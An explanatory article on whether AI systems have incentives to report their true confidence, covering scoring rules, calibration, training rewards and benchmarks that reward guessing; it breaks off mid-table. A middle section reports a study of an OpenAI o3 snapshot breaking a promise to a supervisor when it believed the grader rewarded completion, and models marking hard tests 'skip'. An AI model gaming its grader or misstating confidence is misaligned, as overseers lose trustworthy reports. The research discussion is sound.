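# Incentives for truthful probability reports from AI systems

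## What is a truthful probability report, and in what sense does an AI system have an incentive to give one?

A probability report is a statement of how likely something is, such as "there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow". The source gives the number, and the listener acts on it. The report is truthful if the number equals the source's credence, the probability that the source itself gives to the claim. A source's incentive to report truthfully depends on what it gains or loses from the number it states. Statisticians and economists developed much of the theory for human forecasters and advisers. AI systems now give probability reports too, often because a user asks how sure they are.

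Suppose a doctor describes a patient to a medical assistant built on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one word or word-piece at a time. The assistant answers that it is 80% sure the patient has chronic kidney disease. The number might express an estimate that the network formed from the patient's age, blood pressure and history. It might instead be a habit of phrasing. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models tuned to follow instructions state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Or the network might have produced "80%" because such answers earned reward in training, where the people grading them liked a doctor's assistant to sound fairly sure. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the doctor sees the same number in every case.

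### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

At every step, a language model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities are about text, so they are split among "kidney disease", "CKD" and "renal disease", although a doctor would count all three as one diagnosis. Separately, the network may hold an internal estimate of how likely the answer it has just given is to be right. The stated confidence, the "80%" that reaches the doctor, is also text, which the model generates token by token like the rest of its output.

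Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for the internal estimate in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as it answered trivia questions and rated its confidence in its answers. The probabilities of the answer's tokens, combined in six different ways, explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the network's internal activity just after the end of the answer explained 38%. When the researchers copied that activity from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, without changing the question or answer, the stated confidence fell. So in this model, the stated number draws on something like a self-assessment that forms before the model states a number.

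A model's self-assessment may be poor, and the probability it states may not fully reflect that assessment. *Causal Evidence that Language Models Use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats stated confidence and token-based confidence as two measures that each lose information from a richer internal state, and finds that this state separates right answers from wrong ones only modestly. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a simple classifier reading a forecasting model's internal activity gave probabilities about half as far from the observed frequencies as the model's stated ones. This is some evidence that the model's statements don't fully reflect its self-assessment. But because the researchers trained the classifier to predict which answers were correct, it may pick up information that the network contains but never uses as an estimate of anything. The classifier's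 output would then be a good forecast but not the model's credence.

### Truthful and calibrated are different properties

Truthfulness compares a report with the source's credence. Calibration compares reports with the world: a source is calibrated if the claims it reports at 80% come true 80% of the time, those at 30% come true 30% of the time, and so on. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give the standard formula:

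$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Each of the N reports goes into one of M bins according to its stated probability (Damani and colleagues use ten). For each bin B, conf is the average stated probability and acc is the share of claims that turned out true. The error is the average gap between conf and acc, weighted by the number of reports in each bin.

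Suppose the medical assistant sees 100 patients and states exactly what it believes about each.

| Stated confidence | Patients | Patients who have the disease | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 30 | 15 (50%) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 20 | 4 (20%) | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The calibration error is 0.12 even though every report was truthful, because the assistant's beliefs were inaccurate. Now suppose the assistant keeps the same beliefs but has learned that 49 in 100 patients at this clinic have the disease, and tells the doctor "49%" every time. Its calibration error is now zero, but all 100 reports differ from its credence, and the doctor can no longer tell the likely cases from the unlikely ones.

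Measurements of real models show something close to the second assistant. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared several confidence signals from small Qwen2.5 models on questions the models answered correctly 28% of the time. Stated confidence, after recalibration, had the lowest calibration error (0.037), largely because it clustered near 28%. Agreement among repeated answers had a higher error (0.070) but was twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error also depends on how many bins the evaluator chooses. Going from 15 bins to 10 cut one signal's error from 0.050 to 0.034.

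Imitation can also make a model calibrated without making it truthful. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) cites Stephanie Lin and colleagues' point that a model could be calibrated by copying the way a calibrated person talks. If the people in its training text said "probably" about claims that usually turned out to be true, the model would too, regardless of its own estimates.

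It also matters which of the three numbers a calibration figure describes. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with a confidence score of 70% on each and gets 35 right. The scores are perfectly calibrated. But the model words every answer as "The answer is X", with no hedge, so it sounds close to certain about answers that are wrong 30% of the time.

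### What training rewards

A language model starts with pretraining on a vast quantity of text. The model gives a probability to each possible next token in a passage, and the lower the probability it gave to the actual next token, the larger its penalty. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty. The usual penalty is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a source cannot improve its expected score by reporting anything other than its own credence. But in pretraining, that credence is about the next token. When a medical note says "I am 80% sure", pretraining rewards the model for predicting what the writer put down, not for reporting its own credence in the diagnosis.

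Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more likely. The model writes a response y to a prompt x, some procedure gives the response a reward r(x, y), and an update shifts the parameters so as to raise the expected reward. In the notation of *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), where π is the model's distribution over responses and θ its parameters, the quantity to raise is

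$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

A program can check answers to mathematics, programming and factual questions, and the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward does not depend on stated confidence, so a model that adds "I am certain" to a correct answer receives the same reward as one that adds "this is a guess".

Most requests have no answer that a program can check, so developers also train models on human approval. DeVilling describes three stages. The model first learns from examples of good responses. Next, people compare pairs of its responses and choose the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. In this training, the wording of confidence affects the score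 because it is part of the text that people judge. If they prefer surer-sounding answers, those answers score higher, whatever the model's internal estimate.

### "Incentive" without wanting

A training reward gives a model an incentive to state 80% when responses stating 80% score better on average than responses stating any other number, so that training pushes the model towards stating 80%. People respond to incentives because they want things, but a reward can shape what a model reports without the model wanting anything. After enough training, the model behaves roughly as if it were maximising the score.

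*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as selection among patterns of computation in the network, which gain influence when the behaviour they cause earns reward. Different patterns can cause the same behaviour. Suppose that a grader gives the highest reward for a stated 80% on some type of case. The system could earn that reward by habitually writing "80%" on such cases, by reporting an internal estimate that happens to be 80%, or by working out which answer the grader rewards most. All three earn the same reward, but they can lead to different reports when the cases or the grader change.

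There is some direct evidence that the calculating kind exists. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues call this behavior reward-seeking,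 meaning that the model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

None of those tasks asked for a probability. Still, a model whose honesty about a promise depends on what it thinks will be rewarded could plausibly treat "how sure are you?" the same way. For such a model, the strategic reading, on which the source chooses its number based on what it expects to gain from it, is close to literally true. That reading is also a fair approximation for a model with no concept of a grader, provided that training tried alternative answers often enough for their scores to affect the model's behavior and that the present question resembles the training questions.

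Outside those conditions it misleads. Training cannot reinforce a response that the model never produces, and *The behavioral selection model* suggests that many current models finish training without ever finding tricks that would have scored well. A model can also exploit its grader without reasoning about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by Højmark and colleagues of their study, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests as "skip". The small models that report "95%" for everything are probably similar. It would be a stretch to say that they are deliberately distorting their reports, and it would be wrong to expect them to adjust if the stakes changed.

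### Is there a credence to report?

A sceptic can deny that a language model has anything stable enough for a truthful report to match. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but in 2024 they found the evidence inconclusive and doubted the ways of measuring them. The number a model states is partly random, so asking again might produce a different one. Asking many times and looking at the spread of answers helps, but the spread depends on the "temperature", a setting chosen by the user that makes the model's output more or less varied. Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to produce particular tokens, which can differ from how likely it takes a claim to be.

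Ghosh and colleagues' results for small models support the sceptic's view. The models gave their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. If all three formats reflected one credence, they should rank the questions similarly, but the correlations between them were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. When a model reported confidence of 90 or higher, it still passed 27% of the time, although at 90% confidence the expected score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points for answering and zero for passing.

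Larger models show inconsistencies too. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. In one case a model gave 40% to one range, 38% to the range next to it, and 82% to the two together. Anyone who could bet at those odds could guarantee a profit with a set of bets called a Dutch book. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold. Incoherent reports do not necessarily show that a model has no credences, though. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they can mean that the underlying beliefs are incoherent or that the reports fail to convey them faithfully. Coherence does not prove belief either. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain of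 one absurd outcome is perfectly coherent.

The best current models provide less evidence for the sceptic's view. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of a claim and, in separate conversations, for the probabilities needed to compute it, such as how likely a news source is to be careful and how likely the claim is if the source is careful. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and computed answers differed by less than two percentage points on average. Three others, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, had larger gaps that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

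The most direct test comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, which includes the kidney case among its settings. They gave models the records of 500 real patients and asked about each patient in 16 ways, including asking for a probability, a decision on whether to test, and a response to a bet at stated odds. They then checked whether a single number per patient, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. It predicted them well for the most capable models, and the stated probability alone provided over 90% of that predictive power. Both results were much poorer for weak models. Philosophers may not call the inferred number a belief, but it is enough for judging whether a report is truthful, because the report can be compared with it. If no such number exists, a report can't be judged truthful or untruthful, but calibration can still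 be measured because it requires only reports and outcomes.

Even a capable model may not have a single fixed credence for each question. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each stretch of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers was associated with which stretch of reasoning preceded them. A truthful report should therefore match the credence of a particular run of the model, including its reasoning, and two runs can truthfully give a doctor different probabilities for the same patient.

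## When does a scoring rule make the true estimate the best report?

A source with a definite credence has a reason to report it only if it expects no other number to score better. Weather forecasters faced this problem long before AI developers did. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau warned in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that a grading formula can tempt forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", which means forecasting something other than what they expect because it scores better. He proposed a way of grading probabilities that removes the temptation.

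A scoring rule takes a reported probability and an outcome and returns a number. Write p for the source's credence in some event and q for the probability it reports. If the source receives S(q, 1) when the event happens and S(q, 0) when it does not, its expected score is

$$p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0)$$

Under a proper rule, reporting the true estimate (q = p) always gives the best expected score, meaning the highest if scores are rewards and the lowest if they are penalties. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, this condition was first clearly stated in a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. In a letter about that paper, McCarthy (1981) recalled imagining a customer who pays a weatherman for advice and first has to get him to state his "actual subjective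 probabilities".

### Why the Brier score works

The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It is a penalty. A source with credence p that reports q expects to lose (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. Multiplying out gives

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 \;=\; q^2 - 2pq + p \;=\; (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

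The source cannot change p(1 − p), which reflects its uncertainty about the event. Its report q affects only (q − p)², which is zero when q equals its true estimate p and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, and reporting q instead of p raises the expected penalty by (q − p)².

If the true estimate is p = 0.7 and the loss is the squared error, reporting 70% gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives a smaller loss if the event happens (0.01 instead of 0.09) but a much larger one if it doesn't (0.81 instead of 0.49), so the expected loss rises to 0.25. Reporting 50% also gives an expected loss of 0.25.

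Simpler rules can make an untruthful report the best one. Suppose the source's reward is the probability it gave to whatever occurred, which is q if the event happens and 1 − q if it does not. If its true estimate is p, its expected reward is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q. This is a straight line in q, so the best report is 100% when p is above 0.5 and 0% when p is below 0.5. With p = 0.7, the expected reward is 0.58 for a truthful report, 0.66 for a report of 90% and 0.70 for a report of 100%.

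A scoring rule that penalises the plain distance between report and outcome, instead of its square, can give a better score to a report that differs from the true estimate. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) gives an example. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. A person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a total error of 4/3 whichever ball is drawn. A person who gives each colour a probability of zero has a total error of 1, and so always scores better, even though one of the three colours must come up.

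Meteorologists often report a "skill score", which is a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast divided by the largest improvement possible. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) points out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. When the underlying rule is the Brier score, the gain from reporting something other than the true estimate shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

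### The whole family of proper rules

Two other strictly proper rules are in common use, both of them rewards. The logarithmic rule pays ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. The spherical rule pays

$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}}$$

in the same two cases. The spherical formula makes more sense as geometry. If the credence and the report are arrows with coordinates (p, 1 − p) and (q, 1 − q), the expected score is the length of the first arrow times the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when they point the same way.

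These rules share one structure. For any rule that works as a reward, let G(p) be the expected score of a source that truthfully reports p. Gneiting and Raftery, making rigorous a result that goes back to McCarthy and the statistician Leonard Savage, prove that, under mild technical conditions, a rule is proper exactly when it has the form

$$S(q,1) = G(q) + (1-q)\,G'(q), \qquad S(q,0) = G(q) - q\,G'(q)$$

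for some convex function G, meaning one whose graph never bends downward. G′ is the slope of the graph.

By the two formulas, a source with credence p that reports q has an expected score of G(q) + (p − q)G′(q). This is the height at p of the tangent line to G at q. A convex graph never falls below its tangent lines, so the expected score is at most G(p), which the source gets by reporting p. The Brier score, with its sign reversed to make it a reward, has G(p) = −p(1 − p). At p = 0.7, this curve is at −0.21 and the tangent line drawn at 0.9 is at −0.25, which are the negatives of the two expected losses in the example above. Every strictly convex G gives a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many such rules.

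The statistician Mark Schervish described the same family in 1989 in terms of decisions. Suppose a doctor will order a kidney test if the reported probability of disease is above a threshold t. The penalty is 1 − t for missing a sick patient and t for testing a healthy one, so testing is the better choice exactly when the probability of disease is above t. A source that receives these penalties can't gain by misreporting, but it has no reason to be exact, because any report on the correct side of t leads to the same decision. This one-threshold rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

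Now suppose the source doesn't know which threshold the doctor will use, and average the costs over all thresholds with weights w(t). The loss from reporting q becomes

$$\int_q^1 (1-t)\,w(t)\,dt \;\text{ if the patient is sick,}\qquad \int_0^q t\,w(t)\,dt \;\text{ if not}$$

Schervish proved that essentially every proper rule has this form, up to a constant that the report does not affect. The rule is strictly proper when every interval of thresholds carries some weight. Equal weight everywhere gives a multiple of the Brier score, or the Brier score itself if w(t) = 2. The logarithmic rule has w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), which puts most of the weight near 0 and 1. Levinstein concludes that the right rule for a source depends on the decisions the source expects its credence to guide. For example, if doctors order a test at a 10% risk, a rule with most of its weight around 10% suits them better than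 the Brier score does.

### Small lies are cheap

Schervish's reading also explains why, in practice, proper rules give a strong incentive against large misstatements but only a weak one against small ones. If a source with credence 70% reports 75%, the misreport changes only those decisions whose thresholds fall between the two numbers. These are close calls, where the wrong choice does little harm. Under the Brier score, the misreport adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected penalty per question, while chance moves the score by far more. If such events do happen 70% of the time, it takes more than 1,300 independent questions before the average added penalty is twice its standard error. For a report of 90%, 84 questions are enough.

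The rules differ most in how they penalize large misstatements. This table gives the expected penalty for various reports when the credence is 70%. The three rules use different units, so penalties are comparable only within a column.

| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.0025 | 0.0064 | 0.0026 |
| 90% | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.033 |
| 99% | 0.084 | 0.778 | 0.059 |
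| 100% | 0.090 | unlimited | 0.062 |

If a source's true estimate is 70%, raising its report from 90% to 99% roughly doubles the expected penalty for misreporting under the Brier score and multiplies it by about five under the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic penalty for reporting 100% and being wrong is infinite, so a source that does this even once can never recover its average score.

The choice of scoring rule can change who looks like a good forecaster. Merkle and Steyvers's *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* compared ten people who forecast the same 21 world events. One who favoured extreme probabilities came third under the Brier score and last under the logarithmic rule, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15. Rankings can agree much more closely in larger samples. Bickel's *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (2007)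 used five years of Stanford exams, in which 1,030 students gave probabilities to four possible answers on each question. The students' rankings by total score under the three rules correlated at about 0.99.

On single questions, though, the Stanford students would have had reason to complain under the Brier or spherical rule. With more than two possible answers, those scores depend partly on how a student spreads probability over the wrong ones, so a student can give the right answer a higher probability than a classmate did and still score lower. This can't happen under the logarithmic rule, because the score depends only on the probability given to the right answer. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the public forecasting site Metaculus uses the logarithmic rule, while another, Good Judgment Open, uses the Brier score.

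### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the source cares only about its expected score, that someone observes the outcome, and that the report does not affect the outcome. The last two assumptions often fail for AI systems, whose answers may go unchecked or may change what people do. The proofs also assume that the claim is fixed, but a language model usually chooses its answer as well as its confidence. If only the confidence is scored, the model can then score well by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence near zero. For this reason, *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that also reward correctness.

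The theory also assumes that the source works out its expected score from its own credence, whereas training uses actual outcomes. The medical assistant described earlier truthfully reported 80% for a group of patients of whom only 60% had kidney disease. By its own beliefs, 80% was the best report. But its average Brier score for those patients was 0.28, and a report of 60% would have scored a better 0.24. So training on a proper rule pushes a model's reports towards the frequencies in the data. The reports end up truthful only if the model's own estimates also move towards those frequencies.

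### Risk aversion and lottery payments

People who earn money for their forecasts may care about more than the average payment. Suppose a forecaster receives one dollar minus the Brier score and values money by its square root, so that each extra cent matters less than the one before. With a credence of 70%, this forecaster does best by reporting about 65%. The lower report earns a little less if the event happens and more if it doesn't. The forecaster is poorer when the event doesn't happen, so extra money matters more then.

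Risk aversion pulls reports further towards the middle when the stakes are higher. Bickel cites an earlier calculation in which a forecaster with a credence of 90% reports about 64%. In Bickel's own calculations, the distortion reached about 20 percentage points when the possible gains and losses equalled or exceeded the forecaster's risk tolerance, and stayed below 4 points when that tolerance was ten times greater. The logarithmic rule usually caused the least distortion. A payer who knows exactly how the forecaster values money can adjust the payments to cancel the effect, but payers rarely know this.

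Paying forecasters in chances of winning a prize removes the need to know their attitude to risk. A report of q gives the forecaster a 1 − (1 − q)² probability of winning a fixed prize if the event happens, and 1 − q² if it does not. Since the only outcomes are winning and not winning, cautious and reckless forecasters both want the highest chance of the prize, and by the Brier derivation a truthful report provides it. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* implements this by drawing a random number and awarding the larger of two prizes if the forecast's error is below that number.

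*Metacognition about the past and future* used a related method in an experiment where people rated their confidence in their own decisions. A computer drew a random number between 1 and 100. If the stated confidence was higher than the number, the person won or lost a point depending on whether the decision was right. Otherwise, a lottery decided whether they won or lost the point, with the drawn number as the percentage chance of winning. If a person's true estimate is p and they report q, the expected reward is 2pq − q², which equals p² − (q − p)². A false report therefore again lowers the expected reward by the square of the difference between q and p.

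People may still not report truthfully under such schemes. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* found that reports came closer to the true probabilities in its experiments. But a later study, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), found that when participants had clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were false and only 15% of participants told the truth consistently. The false reports tended towards the middle of the probability scale. Participants were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the numbers behind the incentives.

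The fault seems to lie in how people judge the lotteries, because it appears even when they make no forecast. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), the same researchers let people choose directly from the lotteries that the scoring rule offers, and most did not choose the one with the best chance of winning. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. One possible reason is that reporting 50% looks safe, and the loss from doing so is small and hard to see without calculation. With a credence of 70%, a truthful report gives a 91% chance of the prize if the event happens and 51% if it does not, or 79% overall. Reporting 50% gives a 75% chance either way, which is only four percentage points lower.

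Reinforcement learning trains a language model to increase its average reward, so using the Brier score as the reward doesn't inherently push the model's reports towards 50% the way risk aversion does, unless the developer transforms the reward nonlinearly.

### Contests

When only the best forecaster wins a prize, the report with the best expected score may not be the one most likely to win. Suppose ten forecasters each believe that five independent events all have a 70% probability, and the prize goes to the best total Brier score. If all ten report truthfully, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one of them instead reports 75% for every event, that forecaster beats the other nine whenever at least four of the events happen. Exaggerating makes the forecaster's expected score slightly worse but, by the forecasters' own beliefs, raises the chance of winning from 10% to 53%.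 A developer who trains many versions of a model and keeps whichever scores best on a short test would be running much the same contest.

*A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites two theoretical studies, by Ottaviani and Sørensen and by Lichtendahl and Winkler, which show that, in general, forecasters who compete to be the most accurate gain by misreporting. The survey adds that this can help a listener who combines several forecasts. Competing forecasters rely more on information that only they have, so their forecasts overlap less, and combining them can give a more accurate estimate than combining truthful ones. Someone who hears only one forecaster and takes the number at face value doesn't get this benefit.

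Lotteries can make contests truthful too. Put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher better, and give each of n forecasters this chance of winning the prize:

$$\frac{1}{n}\bigl(1 + \text{own score} - \text{average score of the others}\bigr)$$

The forecasters' chances of winning add up to one, and none is negative. Each forecaster's chance rises linearly with their own score, and they can't influence anyone else's score, so under a proper rule the truthful report is again the best one. But luck decides most of the result. Among ten forecasters, one who scores 0.1 above the rest wins 11% of the time rather than 10%. A competition can instead hold a separate draw for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most draws. This favours skill more strongly as the number of events grows, and truthful reports remain best as long as the forecasters regard the events as independent.

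## Why does grading only for correct answers reward guessing?

A proper scoring rule grades a stated probability, but most tests of language models don't require one. A program or another model compares each answer with a reference, gives one point for a match and zero otherwise, and averages the points into an accuracy score. A model can show that it is unsure only by abstaining, for example by replying "I don't know", which also scores zero.

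Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that grading only for correct answers makes guessing a dominant strategy, meaning one that never scores worse than abstaining and sometimes scores better. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a birthday the model doesn't know. Guessing "September 10" gives the model a 1 in 365 chance of a point that it would be certain to miss by saying "I don't know."

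The formal proof holds whatever the test-taker believes. It assumes that every abstention scores zero and that at least one of a finite set of possible answers would earn the point. At least one answer must then have a positive chance of being right, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. This remains true with a search engine whenever the search fails to settle the question.

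Pretraining leaves models with many questions they can't answer reliably. Text that says "was born on" usually continues with a date, so a pretrained model that never saw a person's birthday spreads its probability over the possible dates and then produces one of them. The token probabilities reflect the model's uncertainty, but the user sees only the date. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, a calibrated pretrained model's rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to decline these questions, but declining them lowers its accuracy score.

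### How large a penalty makes abstaining worthwhile

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is positive exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Call this threshold t. Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% needs 3, and a threshold of 90% needs 9. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering. At 70% sure it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and does better to abstain.

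A grader can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving t points for an abstention and zero for an error. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this scheme into the one with a penalty. Exams for people, including India's JEE and formerly the American SAT, have long used one version or the other. On a question with four options, a penalty of one third of a point cancels the average gain from a blind guess.

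This is close to Schervish's one-threshold rule, under which a source only needs to report a probability on the correct side of t. It also closes a loophole in scoring confidence alone, because a deliberately wrong answer now loses points.

### What popular tests reward

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, surveyed ten benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that featured in prominent public rankings. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions, SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a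 fair reply with factual errors, so a partly invented answer can outscore an honest "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues chose these benchmarks because they are influential, and less prominent ones do reward abstaining. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but separately from accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues showed that abstaining lowered the scores of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions without further instructions, then told the models that errors carried no penalty and that they should always guess.

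| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

When given only the question, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. When both are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy earlier came from abstaining, not from having less knowledge. Telling it to guess made it answer another 62% of the questions but raised its accuracy by only 6 points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was right. Most of its abstentions had been sensible, but it got no credit for them under accuracy grading.

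A test affects a model only if developers act on the score. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do so when they choose data, designs and training methods, but their survey doesn't measure how much scores influence these choices. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA.

Experiments that change the training reward give more direct evidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on medical multiple-choice questions, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a varying reward for "I don't know". As that reward rose from −0.5 to 0.3, the larger model, Qwen-3-4B, went from never abstaining to abstaining 41% of the time. Its wrong answers fell from 39% to 10%, and its right answers from 61% to 48%. The smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, ended up abstaining on every question. At a reward of 0.3,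 answering has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 65%, so a model that could tell its better answers from its worse ones would probably have kept answering some. On mathematics problems, Granite almost never abstained before training, so reinforcement learning had too few abstentions to reinforce, and a moderate abstention reward left its abstention rate at zero.

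### Tests that now penalise errors

Some current tests penalize errors more than abstentions. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, scores models from −100 to 100 by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for refusals. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites the argument about guessing as a reason for this design. Because a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

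The penalty for wrong answers changes the ranking. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 puts it third, behind Gemini 4 Carbon (54) and Claude Opus 5.5 (48). The difference between Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly.

Developers may care more about a composite score than about any single test. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right.

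Even the 5% weight can discourage guessing. Suppose a model gets half the questions right, gets a quarter wrong and abstains on the rest. Its hallucination rate is 50%, and the two components add 0.10 × 50 + 0.05 × (100 − 50) = 7.5 points to its index. If it instead guesses on the last quarter and gets half of those guesses right, its accuracy rises to 62.5%, but its hallucination rate rises to 100% and the two components add only 6.25 points.

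The same index gives a 10% weight to HLE-Diamond, a revised subset of Humanity's Last Exam, which still scores an abstention the same as an error. Outside the index, Artificial Analysis runs a legal test, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, that gives no credit to a document containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. A model can therefore score higher by leaving out a doubtful claim, but not by declining the whole task.

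### Stating the penalty in the question

If a test penalises errors but doesn't state the penalty, the model has to guess how confident it should be before answering. A model that answers whenever it is more than 50% sure does well if the penalty equals the credit for a right answer, but can do badly if the penalty is nine times as large. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which include the scoring system in the prompt. For a threshold of 75%, the prompt instructs the model to abstain if its chance of being right is lower, and states that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. If there is no penalty, the prompt instructs the model to make its best guess. One model can then do best under every penalty, whereas with a hidden penalty, a model that abstains more does best when the penalty is high and one that answers more does best when it is low.

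To see how this affects a developer's choices, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The table shows average scores without and with this check.

| Model | Unstated, penalty 0 | Unstated, penalty 1 | Stated, penalty 0 | Stated, penalty 1 |
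|---|---|---|---|---|
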